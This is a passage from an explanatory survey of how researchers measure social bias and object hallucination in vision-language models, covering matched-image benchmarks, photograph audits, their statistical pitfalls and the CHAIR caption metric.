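The physical characteristics are skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed. The researchers tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and two LLaVA-style models, BakLLaVA and LLaVA-Gemma. These five open models produced over 57 million answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each prompt for a smaller sample.

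Nobody could read that many answers, so the researchers scored them with Perspective, an online service that rates text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. If $t_i$ is the toxicity of the answer to picture $i$ in set $c$, then

$$\text{MaxToxicity}_c = \max_{i \in c} t_i - \min_{i \in c} t_i$$

If the answers for four matched pictures score 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.41, MaxToxicity is 0.38. The average toxicity is only 0.13, which would hide the one offensive answer.

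The results below are for the sets that vary physical characteristics and gender. The 90th percentile is the value that one set in ten exceeds.

| Model | Describe the picture: mean | Describe the picture: 90th percentile | Five keywords for the person's characteristics: mean | Five keywords for the person's characteristics: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
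| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The wording of the prompt affects the results more than the choice of open model does. When the prompt asks for a plain description, toxicity differs little across matched images, even at the 90th percentile. The gaps grow when the prompt asks for the person's characteristics, which can lead the model to judge character from a photograph.

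A positive MaxToxicity score doesn't establish bias by itself, because answers vary at random. Suppose one answer in a hundred is very toxic, whatever group the person belongs to. A set of 10 pictures would then produce at least one such answer about 10% of the time, and a set of 30 about 26%. Larger sets therefore tend to score higher even if the model treats every group alike.

The groups shown in the worst cases provide better evidence. Black people appear in 2 of the 12 pictures in each race-and-gender set, or 17%, but pictures of them accounted for 40–50% of the most toxic answers in the sets above the 90th percentile. Obese people appear in 20% of the pictures that vary physical characteristics and gender, but accounted for 60–80% of the worst cases. Random variation would not overrepresent the same groups in all five open models.

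Some of the effect for obese people may come from the scoring, because Perspective may rate a blunt word like "fat" as toxic even when the word describes only a person's appearance. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may have its own biases about social groups, though its scores agreed substantially with those of human raters.

Their word lists also include judgments of character. InstructBLIP's distinctive words for obese Latino people included "unprofessional", "unmotivated" and "incompetent". LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "terrorist" as a keyword for a Middle Eastern person. Such words may be very rare, since PMI compares rates and can give a high score to a word used only a few times. GPT-4o chose which words reflected stereotypes, and a manual check confirmed 82% of its choices.

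Two other measures test more ordinary behavior. All the models used the fewest words associated with competence for obese and old people. When the models gave numerical ratings of job candidates and employees, there were usually no meaningful differences between groups, except that obese people received lower ratings for job performance, competence and warmth. Among people of the same body type, there was little evidence of a gender difference.

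GPT-4o had the lowest toxicity scores, but it refused to give keywords for obese people 4–6% of the time, about five times its rate for other groups. These refusals may hide some toxic answers, and they mean GPT-4o works less often for obese people. For the open models, Howard and colleagues found that a model's MaxToxicity correlated with that of its language model backbone, and that instructions not to judge people by appearance helped only some models.

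### Changing the picture or the wording

When a question says "the woman in this picture", a biased answer could come from the picture, the word "woman" or both. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *GenderBias-VL*. They generated pictures of people in 177 occupations with Stable Diffusion XL and used an editing model to change each person's apparent gender. They then paired jobs that look or sound similar but have opposite gender majorities in US labor statistics, such as aircraft pilot and flight attendant. This gave 34,581 matched pairs of questions.

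In the combined condition, both the picture and the question change, so "What is the female's occupation in this image?" becomes "What is the male's occupation in this image?" In the picture-only condition, the question always contains the word "person". In the wording-only condition, a gray shape covers the person and only the gender word changes.

The measure uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the two answers. For pictures of occupation $o$, let $b(o)$ be the average difference between the male and female versions in the probability of the correct answer:

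$$b(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(o \mid \text{male version}) - P(o \mid \text{female version})\right]$$

For a male-dominated job $m$ and a female-dominated job $f$, the bias of the pair is

$$B(m, f) = \frac{b(m) - b(f)}{2}$$

Suppose a model gives "pilot" a probability of 0.95 for pictures of male pilots and 0.70 for pictures of female pilots. It gives "flight attendant" a probability of 0.60 for male flight attendants and 0.90 for female ones. Then $b(m)$ is 0.25, $b(f)$ is $-0.30$, and the bias is 0.275, or 27.5 percentage points. The overall score is the average absolute bias across 486 pairs.

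The table gives results for the 2023 models' closest relatives and Qwen-VL. Accuracy and the effect of option order are for the combined condition.

| Model | Bias, combined | Bias, picture only | Bias, wording only | Accuracy | Accuracy change when options swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.85 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 52.15 | 95.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.91 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 59.08 | 81.08 |
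| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 3.29 | 3.36 | 2.37 | 67.70 | 59.77 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 2.72 | 1.58 | 2.05 | 59.74 | 73.02 |
| InstructBLIP | 4.10 | 3.23 | 3.41 | 77.52 | 14.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 6.48 | 5.77 | 4.75 | 77.56 | 8.84 |
| Qwen-VL | 4.07 | 4.54 | 2.96 | 74.27 | 23.27 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 0 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has the lowest combined bias of the real models in the table, but it almost always chose the job listed in the same position. Its accuracy averaged 52% and changed by 96 points depending on the position of the correct answer, so it was right almost 100% of the time with the answer in one position and about 4% of the time with it in the other. The person's gender can hardly affect answers that don't depend on the picture, which is also why random guessing scores zero bias. In Howard and colleagues' keyword test, which had no options to order, the same model had some of the largest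 gaps between groups.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable, and that this is probably inevitable because better models fit a biased world more closely. A simpler explanation for part of the trend, based on the table, is that weak models don't use the picture enough for its gender cues to affect their answers. Models with the same accuracy can also differ in bias. InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 both answered about 77.5% correctly, but mPLUG-Owl2's bias was more than 1.5 times InstructBLIP's.

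The averages also hide large biases for some occupations. mPLUG-Owl2's largest bias was 34 points, for chief executive and executive secretary. Excluding one model that did worse than chance, the correlation between a model's bias for an occupation and the shares of men and women who hold it in the United States averaged 0.68.

Gender words and gendered appearance had similar effects. For InstructBLIP, changing one word beside a gray shape shifted the probabilities about as much as changing the person in the picture. Across occupations, the biases from words and from appearance had an average correlation of 0.77. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which handles both kinds of input. But an image encoder trained on web captions could learn the same stereotypes independently, so the correlation doesn't show where the visual bias began.

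They also tested the encoders alone, by checking which of the two job titles each encoder matched with the picture. The encoders were more biased than the full models, but the correlation between encoder bias and full-model bias across job pairs averaged only 0.26. This average includes LLaVA-1.5-7B, which mostly ignored the picture and had a correlation of zero. Among models that answered well, InstructBLIP had a correlation of 0.44 and InternLM-XComposer2 had 0.52. The low average is weak evidence that the encoder contributes little to the full model's bias.

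### Editing only the face

Because generated pictures may not resemble the photographs people upload, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from real ones in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They took 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations, and used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two genders. The editing prompt fixed the clothes, pose, background, expression and approximate age, and allowed changes to hair only where the new face required them. The resulting set, FOCUS, has 480 images.

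The accompanying REFLECT tests include newer models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, and DeepSeek-VL2. In the first test, a model sees two versions of the same photograph and chooses who appears to earn more, who appears better educated, or whom it would rather approach for directions. Chen and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the pictures, and kept the answer only if the model chose the same person both times. This removes the position bias that spoiled LLaVA-1.5-7B's results. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because models refused to answer.

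With ten groups there are 45 possible pairings. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that group $i$ wins against group $j$, the average departure from an even split is

$$\text{Pol} = \frac{1}{45} \sum_{i<j} \left| w_{ij} - 0.5 \right|$$

Llama 3.2 scored 0.39 for income, 0.18 for education and 0.26 for directions. A score of 0.39 means the favored group won about 89% of the time in a typical pairing. Models generally picked men as higher earners and preferred to approach women. White men often won the income comparisons, and Black women lost to nearly every other group.

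The high scores are less surprising given the test's prompt, which asks the model to estimate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. A model that has learned the stereotypes and follows the instruction will score high. Chen and colleagues report stable results with other wordings, but their second test is a better guide to a model's default assumptions. It shows one picture and asks for the person's salary bracket or education, without mentioning stereotypes.

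In that test, men received higher salary estimates than women, and most other racial groups received lower estimates than white people. Llama 3.2 had larger racial gaps than Qwen3-VL-Plus. For education, Llama 3.2 favored women and Qwen3-VL-Plus favored men, so ranking these models by gender bias would depend on the question. Chen and colleagues left out DeepSeek-VL2's average gaps because it often gave the same option for every picture, which would have looked fair.

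In a third test, the model sees a job applicant's biography along with the picture and recommends a salary. Every biography appears with every face for that job, for a total of 4,000 combinations per job. Changing only the face changed the recommended salary. The racial gaps were largest for chief executives and smaller or reversed in some other jobs.

Answers on FOCUS also vary for reasons unrelated to a person's group. When Chen and colleagues flipped the pictures left to right, 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers changed. A different answer for one matched pair is therefore weak evidence of bias. The differences between groups did not change significantly, so the group results are more trustworthy than any single example.

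### Keeping the person and changing the place

*Cultural counterfactuals*, from the technology company Thoughtworks, reverses the design by putting the same person in front of different backgrounds. Religion, nationality and income are hard to show in a face, but a church, a mosque or a poor neighborhood can suggest them. The researchers generated pictures of people and used an editing model to insert them into real photographs of places. The dataset has 59,827 pictures in 10,331 matched sets, covering six religions, eight countries and three income levels.

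Researchers collected more than nine million responses from open models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.6. The background changed the salaries and rents that models recommended, but the effect of the same background differed between models. The most toxic answers disproportionately involved certain religions and low-income settings. Some backgrounds also made refusals much more common, which can lower a model's toxicity score.

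Different answers for two settings don't mean the same thing as different answers for two faces, because a setting can contain relevant information. A house is some evidence of what its occupant can afford, so a model that suggests a lower rent in a poor neighborhood may be using relevant information, whereas a mosque is not evidence of low pay. Thoughtworks adds that models that often fail to recognize the setting can also give varying answers, so variation alone doesn't prove bias. The models recognized income level less easily than religion or nationality, which makes the income results harder to interpret.

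The recognition scores may also favor the Qwen2.5-VL family. The researchers used its 32-billion-parameter model to discard pictures whose setting it misidentified, and then tested a smaller Qwen2.5-VL, among others.

### Can a picture change only a person's race?

Xiao and colleagues criticize PAIRS for its small size and "unrigorous evaluation methods". They describe it as 40 pictures of 10 work scenes, but the published set has 80 pictures of 20 scenes. Fraser and Kiritchenko agree that the set is small and leaves out many groups and situations. The gender result has still held up in GenderBias-VL, which used a much larger set of job pairs, different pictures and mostly newer models. The racial results about crime have less support because they depend on a few scenes and on a search for distinctive words.

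More pictures reduce random error but don't remove flaws that the generator repeats. Stable Diffusion also learned from web captions, so it may draw obese people sweating more often than thin people in the same job. If it does, a model that writes "sweaty" is describing the picture correctly. The word was on LLaVA-1.5-7B's list for obese Latino people, but word counts don't show whether the sweat was visible.

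Fraser and Kiritchenko answer this objection by arguing that it is also a problem if small, irrelevant differences between pictures increase a model's bias. This is a good reason to worry about how the model will behave in use, but relying on it means giving up the claim that the person's appearance alone caused the difference. Howard and colleagues ran their prompts on 4,934 real photographs and again found the most toxic answers for Black people. This makes it less likely that the image generator alone produced the effect, but the photographs were not matched, so differences in the scenes could still be a cause.

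Chen and colleagues' edits come closest to isolating the face. Pixel differences inside the face were about six times as large as those outside it. An automated check found that 12% of the pictures had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph, but removing those pictures left the results for directions much the same. Changes in apparent age are harder to rule out, and an older face could raise a salary estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their results as differences under this editing method, not as effects of race or gender alone.

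A deeper objection is that one cannot change a person's race or gender and leave the rest of the person unchanged. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes this argument against counterfactual tests of racial discrimination, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart raise related concerns about machine learning. Race affects where people live, how others treat them and which opportunities they get. A Black applicant with the same history as a white applicant may have overcome obstacles that the white applicant never faced, so the same history means something different for each of them.

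Howard and colleagues accept this for human beings but reply that their tests change pictures, which have no life history. The reply holds for the narrow claim that a model responds differently to two pictures, but someone still has to decide which visible features count as markers of race. If an image editor changes skin tone and facial features but keeps the original hairstyle, the test covers only those features. A generator prompted for "a Black woman" may also change hair, makeup and jewelry. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same model without either being wrong.

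The reply also limits what the tests can show about people in ordinary photographs, where clothes, settings and poses vary with race and gender. Chen and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's salary estimates on FOCUS with those on VisBias, a collection of real photographs without matched scenes. The answers for women departed from the overall pattern 1.8 times as much on VisBias as on FOCUS, and those for men 2.5 times as much. Part of the increase may reflect real differences between the people and jobs shown. But if a model also relies on stereotypes about clothing or settings, tests with matched images won't detect them, because those details are the same for every group.

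## Tests with photographs of real people

Ordinary photographs can reveal stereotypes that matched images miss, but they make it harder to tell why a model's answers differ. If a model answers differently for men and women, it may be responding to a background object, such as a toolbox, rather than to the person's gender.

### Gender gaps in 22 open models

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach, Huang and colleagues tried to remove one such cause, visible signs of a person's job, before asking any questions. They used five sets of 1,000 pictures, each with equal numbers of men and women. Two sets came from FairFace, a collection of face photographs, one with a tight crop and one with a wider margin. The others came from MIAP, Phase and PATA, which show more of the surroundings. The researchers used a separate model, InternVL2-40B, to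 check whether each picture showed a recognizable job, and dropped any picture for which it gave "yes" a probability above 25%. This removed about half of PATA. On 5,971 pictures, InternVL2-40B's judgments agreed well with GPT-4V's (kappa 0.72).

The researchers then asked 22 models, with 1 to 34 billion parameters, about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. A typical question was "Can this person work independently?", with the options yes, no and unsure. They varied the wording and the order of the options, which gave 648 possible versions for each of the three groups of questions.

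For each question $q$, they compared the average probability of "yes" for pictures of men and of women:

$$\Delta(q) = \mu_{\text{men}}(q) - \mu_{\text{women}}(q)$$

A model counted as biased on a question if a statistical test showed that a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The model's overall score was the share of questions on which it counted as biased. The table lists the strongest associations, averaged over the models.

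| | Higher probability of "yes" for women | Higher probability of "yes" for men |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | friendly, creative, enthusiastic, generous, passionate | irritable, stubborn, arrogant, moody, humble |
| Skills | communicate effectively, maintain consistency, multitask, plan effectively, follow protocols | lead, work under pressure |
| Occupations | hairdresser, nurse, designer, secretary, receptionist | construction worker, laborer, carpenter, mechanic, chief |

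Eight of the ten traits most associated with men were negative. To check that this did not depend on the choice of words, the researchers repeated the test with adjectives that writers use more often for one gender than the other. The four adjectives most associated with men were "sullen", "weird", "notorious" and "awful". Writers use all four more often for women, so the models were not simply repeating which adjectives accompany which gender in text.

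The models' gender associations for occupations mostly matched the American workforce in 2023, when women made up 92% of hairdressers and 87% of registered nurses but only 3% of carpenters. But the models associated "cleaner" with men, though more than 88% of American cleaners are women, and "designer" with women, though the job is split almost evenly between men and women.

Newer and stronger models had more occupational bias by this measure. Three InternVL2 models had significant gaps for more than 80% of occupations, and LLaVA-1.6-34B had them for 80%, while most LLaVA-1.5 models were below 40%. The researchers suspect that the language model explains part of this, because the LLaVA-1.6 versions with Vicuna also showed little bias. The pattern did not hold for skills. LLaVA-1.5-7B had significant gaps for 95% of them, the highest share of any model, and the closely related LLaVA-RLHF-7B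 had the lowest, at 10%.

These percentages measure how many gaps are statistically significant, but not how large they are. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.10 across pictures. With 2,500 pictures of each gender, a gap of just under one percentage point is significant. A model with a one-point gap for all 40 occupations would then score 100%, while a model with 30-point gaps for ten occupations and none for the rest would score 25%. If a model's answers vary a lot for unrelated reasons, its gaps must also be larger to be significant, which may make weak models look less biased than they are. The InternVL2 result therefore shows that its gaps were more widespread, not that they were larger. GenderBias-VL, which did measure size, also found more bias in more capable models.

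Twelve of the 22 models chose "unsure" less than 15% of the time, although the questions could not be answered from the pictures. InternVL2-26B chose it most often, at 57%, yet it was one of the three InternVL2 models with gaps for more than 80% of occupations. This is possible because the measure uses the probability of "yes" even when "unsure" is the most likely answer. If a model gives "unsure" a probability of 0.60 for everyone, and "yes" 0.25 for men and 0.15 for women, a user may see only "unsure" and not notice the gap.

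### Choosing between two faces

For ModSCAN, Jiang and colleagues removed nearly all of the surroundings by using cropped faces of adults from UTKFace, a collection labelled by age, gender and race. They placed the faces side by side in pairs. By these labels, 2,604 pairs differed only in gender and another 7,378 only in race. They then asked each model to locate, for example, the nurse. LLaVA-1.5 answered "left" or "right", while MiniGPT-v2 and CogVLM, another open model, drew a box around a face.

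The bias score is the average distance between each group's share of the choices and an equal share. For gender, it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-v2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ten occupations | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Gender, ten descriptions such as "attractive person" | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Race, ten occupations | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Race, ten descriptions | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

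A gender score of 0.33 means that LLaVA-1.5 chose the favored gender for an occupation about 83% of the time on average. Race scores have a lower maximum because each picture shows only two of the four races. If every pairing is equally common, no race can be chosen more than half the time, and the highest possible score is about 0.17. All the race scores in the table are more than half of that. For example, LLaVA-1.5 picked the Black face over the Asian face as the firefighter 80% of the time.

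For about nine of the ten occupations, the models favored the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. For some, including nursing, their choices were more lopsided than the actual workforce. When all three models picked the same face, the gender score for occupations rose to 0.43, so their shared choices were more stereotyped than those of any one model.

The question implies that one of the two people is a nurse and doesn't include "neither" as an option. The results therefore show which face a model picks as the better fit, but not whether it would call either person a nurse without being asked.

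Jiang and colleagues also tested pictures without people, such as a mountain, and had the models complete a sentence about whether the climber was male or female. LLaVA-1.5 chose "male" every time. When they replaced the mountain with a blank white picture, the model still chose "male" 81% of the time, so most of this preference came from the wording. The picture mattered more when CogVLM was tested on cars. It almost always chose a male owner for both a luxury car and a dilapidated one, but had almost no preference with a blank picture.

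### Direct questions and free descriptions

A model that answers direct questions carefully may still use stereotypes when helping with another task. In *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations using 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. They used direct questions to test for what they call explicit bias, and helping tasks to test for implicit bias. In psychology, these terms distinguish conscious from unconscious attitudes, but here they refer only to the type of task.

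The direct questions covered each person's income, education, politics and religion, and offered no "can't tell" option. LLaVA-1.6-13B guessed higher incomes for men than for women and assigned religion by apparent ethnicity. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution, to measure how much the answers differed between groups. For religion, LLaVA-1.6's divergence was 0.195 for Asian people and 0.0003 for women. Llama 3.2 Vision's was 0.115 for Asian people and 0.0009 for women.

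The models also compared pairs of people and then answered a reversed version of the same question. LLaVA-1.6 gave differing answers for 21% of pairs when asked about education and for none when asked about income. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the figures were 1% for education and 11% for income. The researchers treat these differences as signs of bias, but the count doesn't record which group an answer favored. A model that misinterpreted the reversed wording would produce the same result.

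In the description task, each model wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph. "Doctor" was among LLaVA-1.6's distinctive words for men, and "nurses" was among those for women. The set has equal numbers of male and female doctors, and of male and female nurses, so unequal numbers can't explain this difference. It could still come from other details in the photographs, for instance if the male doctors wear stethoscopes more often. Other words are harder to call biased, such as "hijab", which was distinctive of Middle Eastern people for every model but may simply describe their clothing.

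In the last task, models had to complete a personal information form, such as one that gives an occupation but leaves the religion blank. Huang and colleagues conclude that bias was stronger in this task than in the direct questions. The evidence for this comes from commercial models, because Llama 3.2 Vision refused 94% of the forms and LLaVA-1.6 failed to complete 57%.

In *How LLMs See People*, Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2025) examined what newer open models mention when describing people. They gave random celebrity photographs to Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and asked for detailed, objective descriptions without assumptions beyond what was visible. They collected 300 descriptions from Qwen and 1,000 from Llama. Both models mentioned hair most often. In Llama's descriptions, "woman" and "man" came next, while Qwen rarely used gender words and wrote more about posture, body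 and accessories.

Roxo and colleagues also grouped words that often appeared near each other. In Llama's descriptions, one group included "woman", "attire", "elegance" and "professional", and another included "man", "face", "shoulders" and "expression". This suggests a difference in emphasis, but the researchers did not directly compare descriptions of men and women. Qwen mostly left out gender words, which avoids naming the wrong gender, but the rest of its descriptions may still differ between men and women.

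Asking for objectivity did not always work. In one description, Llama wrote that a woman's demeanor "exudes confidence and poise", which is more than a close-up of her face can show.

### Audits of current models in 2026

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) measured unsupported claims and group differences separately. It used 1,505 UTKFace photographs and 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions included the evidence needed to answer them, such as a statement that a candidate met every qualification. Others asked about something a face can't show, such as whether the person was a nurse or a doctor, so the correct answer was "Cannot tell".

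The table shows how often each model gave some other answer to the unanswerable questions, and the largest difference in that rate between any two groups. The last column gives the share of free-text answers that another language model classified as biased.

| Model | Unsupported answers | Largest gap between groups, in points | Free-text answers judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 5.4% | 7.1 | 12.2% |
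| GPT-5.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| InternVL3 | 7.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.1% | 11.7 | 7.8% |
| CogVLM | 30.6% | 2.7 | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.9% | 8.1 | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.2% | 9.3 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 99.0% | 0.7 | 14.6% |

Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest gap between groups because it made unsupported claims about nearly everyone. A test that measured only this gap would have ranked it first. Ovis2.5 made the fewest unsupported claims but made them more often about some groups than others. Qwen3-VL, though newer, gave more than twice as many unsupported answers as Qwen2.5-VL.

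The researchers kept the answer options in the same order for every model. This makes the comparison consistent, but a model that favors the first option would look confident even if the photograph had no effect on its answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a strong preference of this kind in GenderBias-VL. Repeating the questions with the options in a different order would show how much of Llama's 99% comes from position.

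Other current models avoid such questions so often that the older tests no longer work well. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of several tests and counted the answers that could not be used to compare groups.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemma 3 27B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
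| 22-model study | 90% | 86% | 71% |
| ModSCAN | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| PAIRS | 35% | 41% | 61% |

Models are usually right to decline these questions, but their refusals leave researchers with few answers to check for bias. Researchers who have the weights can still compare the probabilities that models assign to "yes", as Girrbach, Huang and colleagues did. *DeepBias* (2026) raises two further concerns about fixed tests: the questions may end up in training data, and scoring only a model's first response can miss deeper biases.

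Hirota, Boone and colleagues avoided all refusals by presenting the photograph as a picture of the user and then asking for something unrelated to it, such as a story about an imaginary person. Mechanics appeared more often in stories for male users, and nurses in stories for female users. On a scale from 0 to 100, gender bias in the stories ranged from 21 to 48 for the sixteen open models and from 14 to 26 for four commercial ones. InternVL3.5 scored 41, 48 and 28 in its 8-, 14- and 38-billion-parameter versions, so larger models were not consistently more or less biased.

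The researchers accept that a model may give the character the user's gender, but they argue that the character's job should not depend on it. The source of the bias is hard to locate because, once a model has made the character a woman, associations learned from text alone could lead the model to make her a nurse.

### Objects and backgrounds that reveal gender

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) raise the most serious objection to photograph tests in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. They examined four common datasets, COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE, and trained small classifiers to guess a person's gender from only part of the information in each picture. Random guessing would be right half the time.

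| Information given to the classifier | Correct guesses across the four sets |
|---|---|
| List of objects in the picture | 71–81% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 58–66% |
| Colors, in a thumbnail of 8 by 8 pixels | 56–68% |
| Brightness, in a thumbnail of the same size | 50–60% |

If $g$ is the person's gender and $b$ stands for everything else in the picture, the rate of "yes" answers for a group is

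$$P(\text{yes} \mid g) = \sum_b P(\text{yes} \mid g, b)\, P(b \mid g)$$

Suppose a model, when asked whether a person could be a mechanic, outputs "yes" for 60% of pictures with tools and 20% of pictures without them, regardless of the person's gender. If tools appear with 50% of the men and 20% of the women, the model outputs "yes" for 40% of the men and 28% of the women. The 12-point gender gap in the test results comes entirely from the difference in how often tools appear.

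To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers altered the pictures and measured the gap again. They asked the same kinds of question as the 22-model study, but compared how often each model chose "yes" instead of its probability. If $M$ is the original gap and $M'$ the gap after the alteration, the change is

$$\delta = 100 \times \left| \frac{M - M'}{M} \right|$$

The table shows the change on MIAP after the mildest version of each alteration.

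| Model | Colors shifted | Brightness changed | 10% of objects masked | Background blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% | 2% | 19% | 16% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4% | 6% | 35% | 88% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3% | 1% | 11% | 6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23% | 5% | 49% | 23% |
| EAGLE-8B | 4% | 1% | 23% | 13% |

On COCO-gender, a mild background blur changed the gap by 166% for LLaVA-OneVision and 175% for mPLUG-Owl3. On FACET, masking objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased. Masking objects also changed results for CLIP-type encoders by up to 25%, and blurring backgrounds changed them by up to 51%.

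Brightness serves as a control because it predicts gender poorly in three of the four sets. Changing it barely moved the gaps, so the large effects of other alterations probably didn't come merely from altering the images. But across all the alterations to the generative models, the correlation between how well a feature predicted gender and how far altering it moved the gap was only 0.31, which means much of the variation has other causes.

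The percentages can also exaggerate the effect because they are relative to the original gap, and the researchers excluded only gaps below half a percentage point. A gap that grows from 1 point to 2.75 points has changed by 175%, though both gaps are small. In addition, some of the "objects" are clothes. The list for a picture of a tennis player, for example, includes a skirt, and it is debatable whether a skirt distracts from the person's gender or is part of how viewers perceive it.

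The objection applies less to the other photograph tests in this section. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues used full pictures, while Girrbach, Huang and colleagues used close crops and removed pictures that showed a job. ModSCAN used only faces. Cropping doesn't fully solve the problem, because faces also differ in expression and makeup. If the women in a set smile more than the men, a model may call them friendlier because of the smiles.

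A photograph test can fail if the model can answer without looking at the picture. In *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran several tests on LLaVA-1.6 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with and without the images. Adding the pictures did not improve performance on PATA's own caption questions, and sometimes lowered it. On VLStereoSet, which asks models to choose between stereotypical and other captions, the pictures reduced the bias score by only about 5 points for three of the four models. Such tests therefore mostly measure how models respond to text. The 22-model study used PATA's photographs but wrote its own questions, so this flaw doesn't directly apply to it.

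Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a photograph set free of misleading features, because nobody can label and balance every color and background. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to alterations. By their reasoning, a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% is more trustworthy than a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. They also suggest combining the two numbers:

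$$\beta = \text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a fraction and $\alpha$ sets how much stability matters. The ranking depends on $\alpha$. In the example, the model with the smaller gap still has the better combined score unless $\alpha$ is greater than 2. Publishing both numbers separately would avoid this problem.

They do not consider generated pictures a solution, because image generators have biases of their own. But the link between women and nursing appears in tests with both photographs and generated pictures. Differences in scenery can't easily explain the link in PAIRS, where the scenes match, and an image generator can't explain it in ModSCAN, where the faces are real.

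## Invented objects and details, and the effect of the instruction data

Tests for invented objects have right answers because a photograph shows whether a person is holding a clipboard, though it rarely shows whether she is a nurse. Researchers can therefore score these tests without comparing groups of people. Two research groups have retrained MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on altered instruction data and measured the errors before and after, which tests the data's influence more directly than an audit can.

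### Counting absent objects in captions

The best-known measure is CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program searches each caption for COCO's 80 kinds of object and their synonyms, then checks them against the objects that annotators marked in the picture. It gives two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

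Suppose a picture shows a woman in scrubs on a chair beside a bed, and a model writes, "A caring woman in scrubs sits on a chair by a bed, holding a clipboard and a cup." She is holding neither. The program finds four listed objects (person, chair, bed and cup), and the cup is not in the picture, so $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 1/4, or 25%. If a second caption reads "A woman sits on a chair", it adds two objects and no errors. Over both captions, $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 1/6, or 17%, and $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 1/2, or 50%.

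The invented clipboard doesn't affect either score, because clipboards aren't on COCO's list of objects. Stethoscopes aren't on it either, and the only item of clothing is a tie. The word "caring" doesn't affect the scores because it doesn't name an object. A model can therefore get a perfect CHAIR score and still invent much of what it writes about a person.

The program also misses many of the objects named in captions. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, listed by hand the objects in LLaVA's captions for 100 pictures. Word matching found only 59% of them. When they added a language model, the search found all of them but also made a few errors, such as counting "night" in "night scene" as an object.

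### How far caption length explains the scores

Li and colleagues calculated CHAIR for 2,000 COCO pictures, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. One asked for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description".

| Model | Short caption: $\text{CHAIR}_S$ | Short caption: average length | Brief description: $\text{CHAIR}_S$ | Brief description: $\text{CHAIR}_I$ | Brief description: average length |
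|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4% | 35.8 | 76.8% | 30.2% | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 32.7% | 64.3 | 62.7% | 18.8% | 90.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5% | 24.7 | 31.5% | 9.2% | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7% | 8.5 | 3.4% | 2.5% | 7.5 |

InstructBLIP looks far more accurate than the others, but its captions are also much shorter. A rough calculation can adjust for this. Take the lengths as word counts, and suppose that every word has the same small chance $r$ of introducing an absent object. The share of captions of length $L$ with at least one such object is then about $1 - e^{-rL}$, which gives

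$$r = \frac{-\ln(1 - \text{CHAIR}_S)}{L}$$

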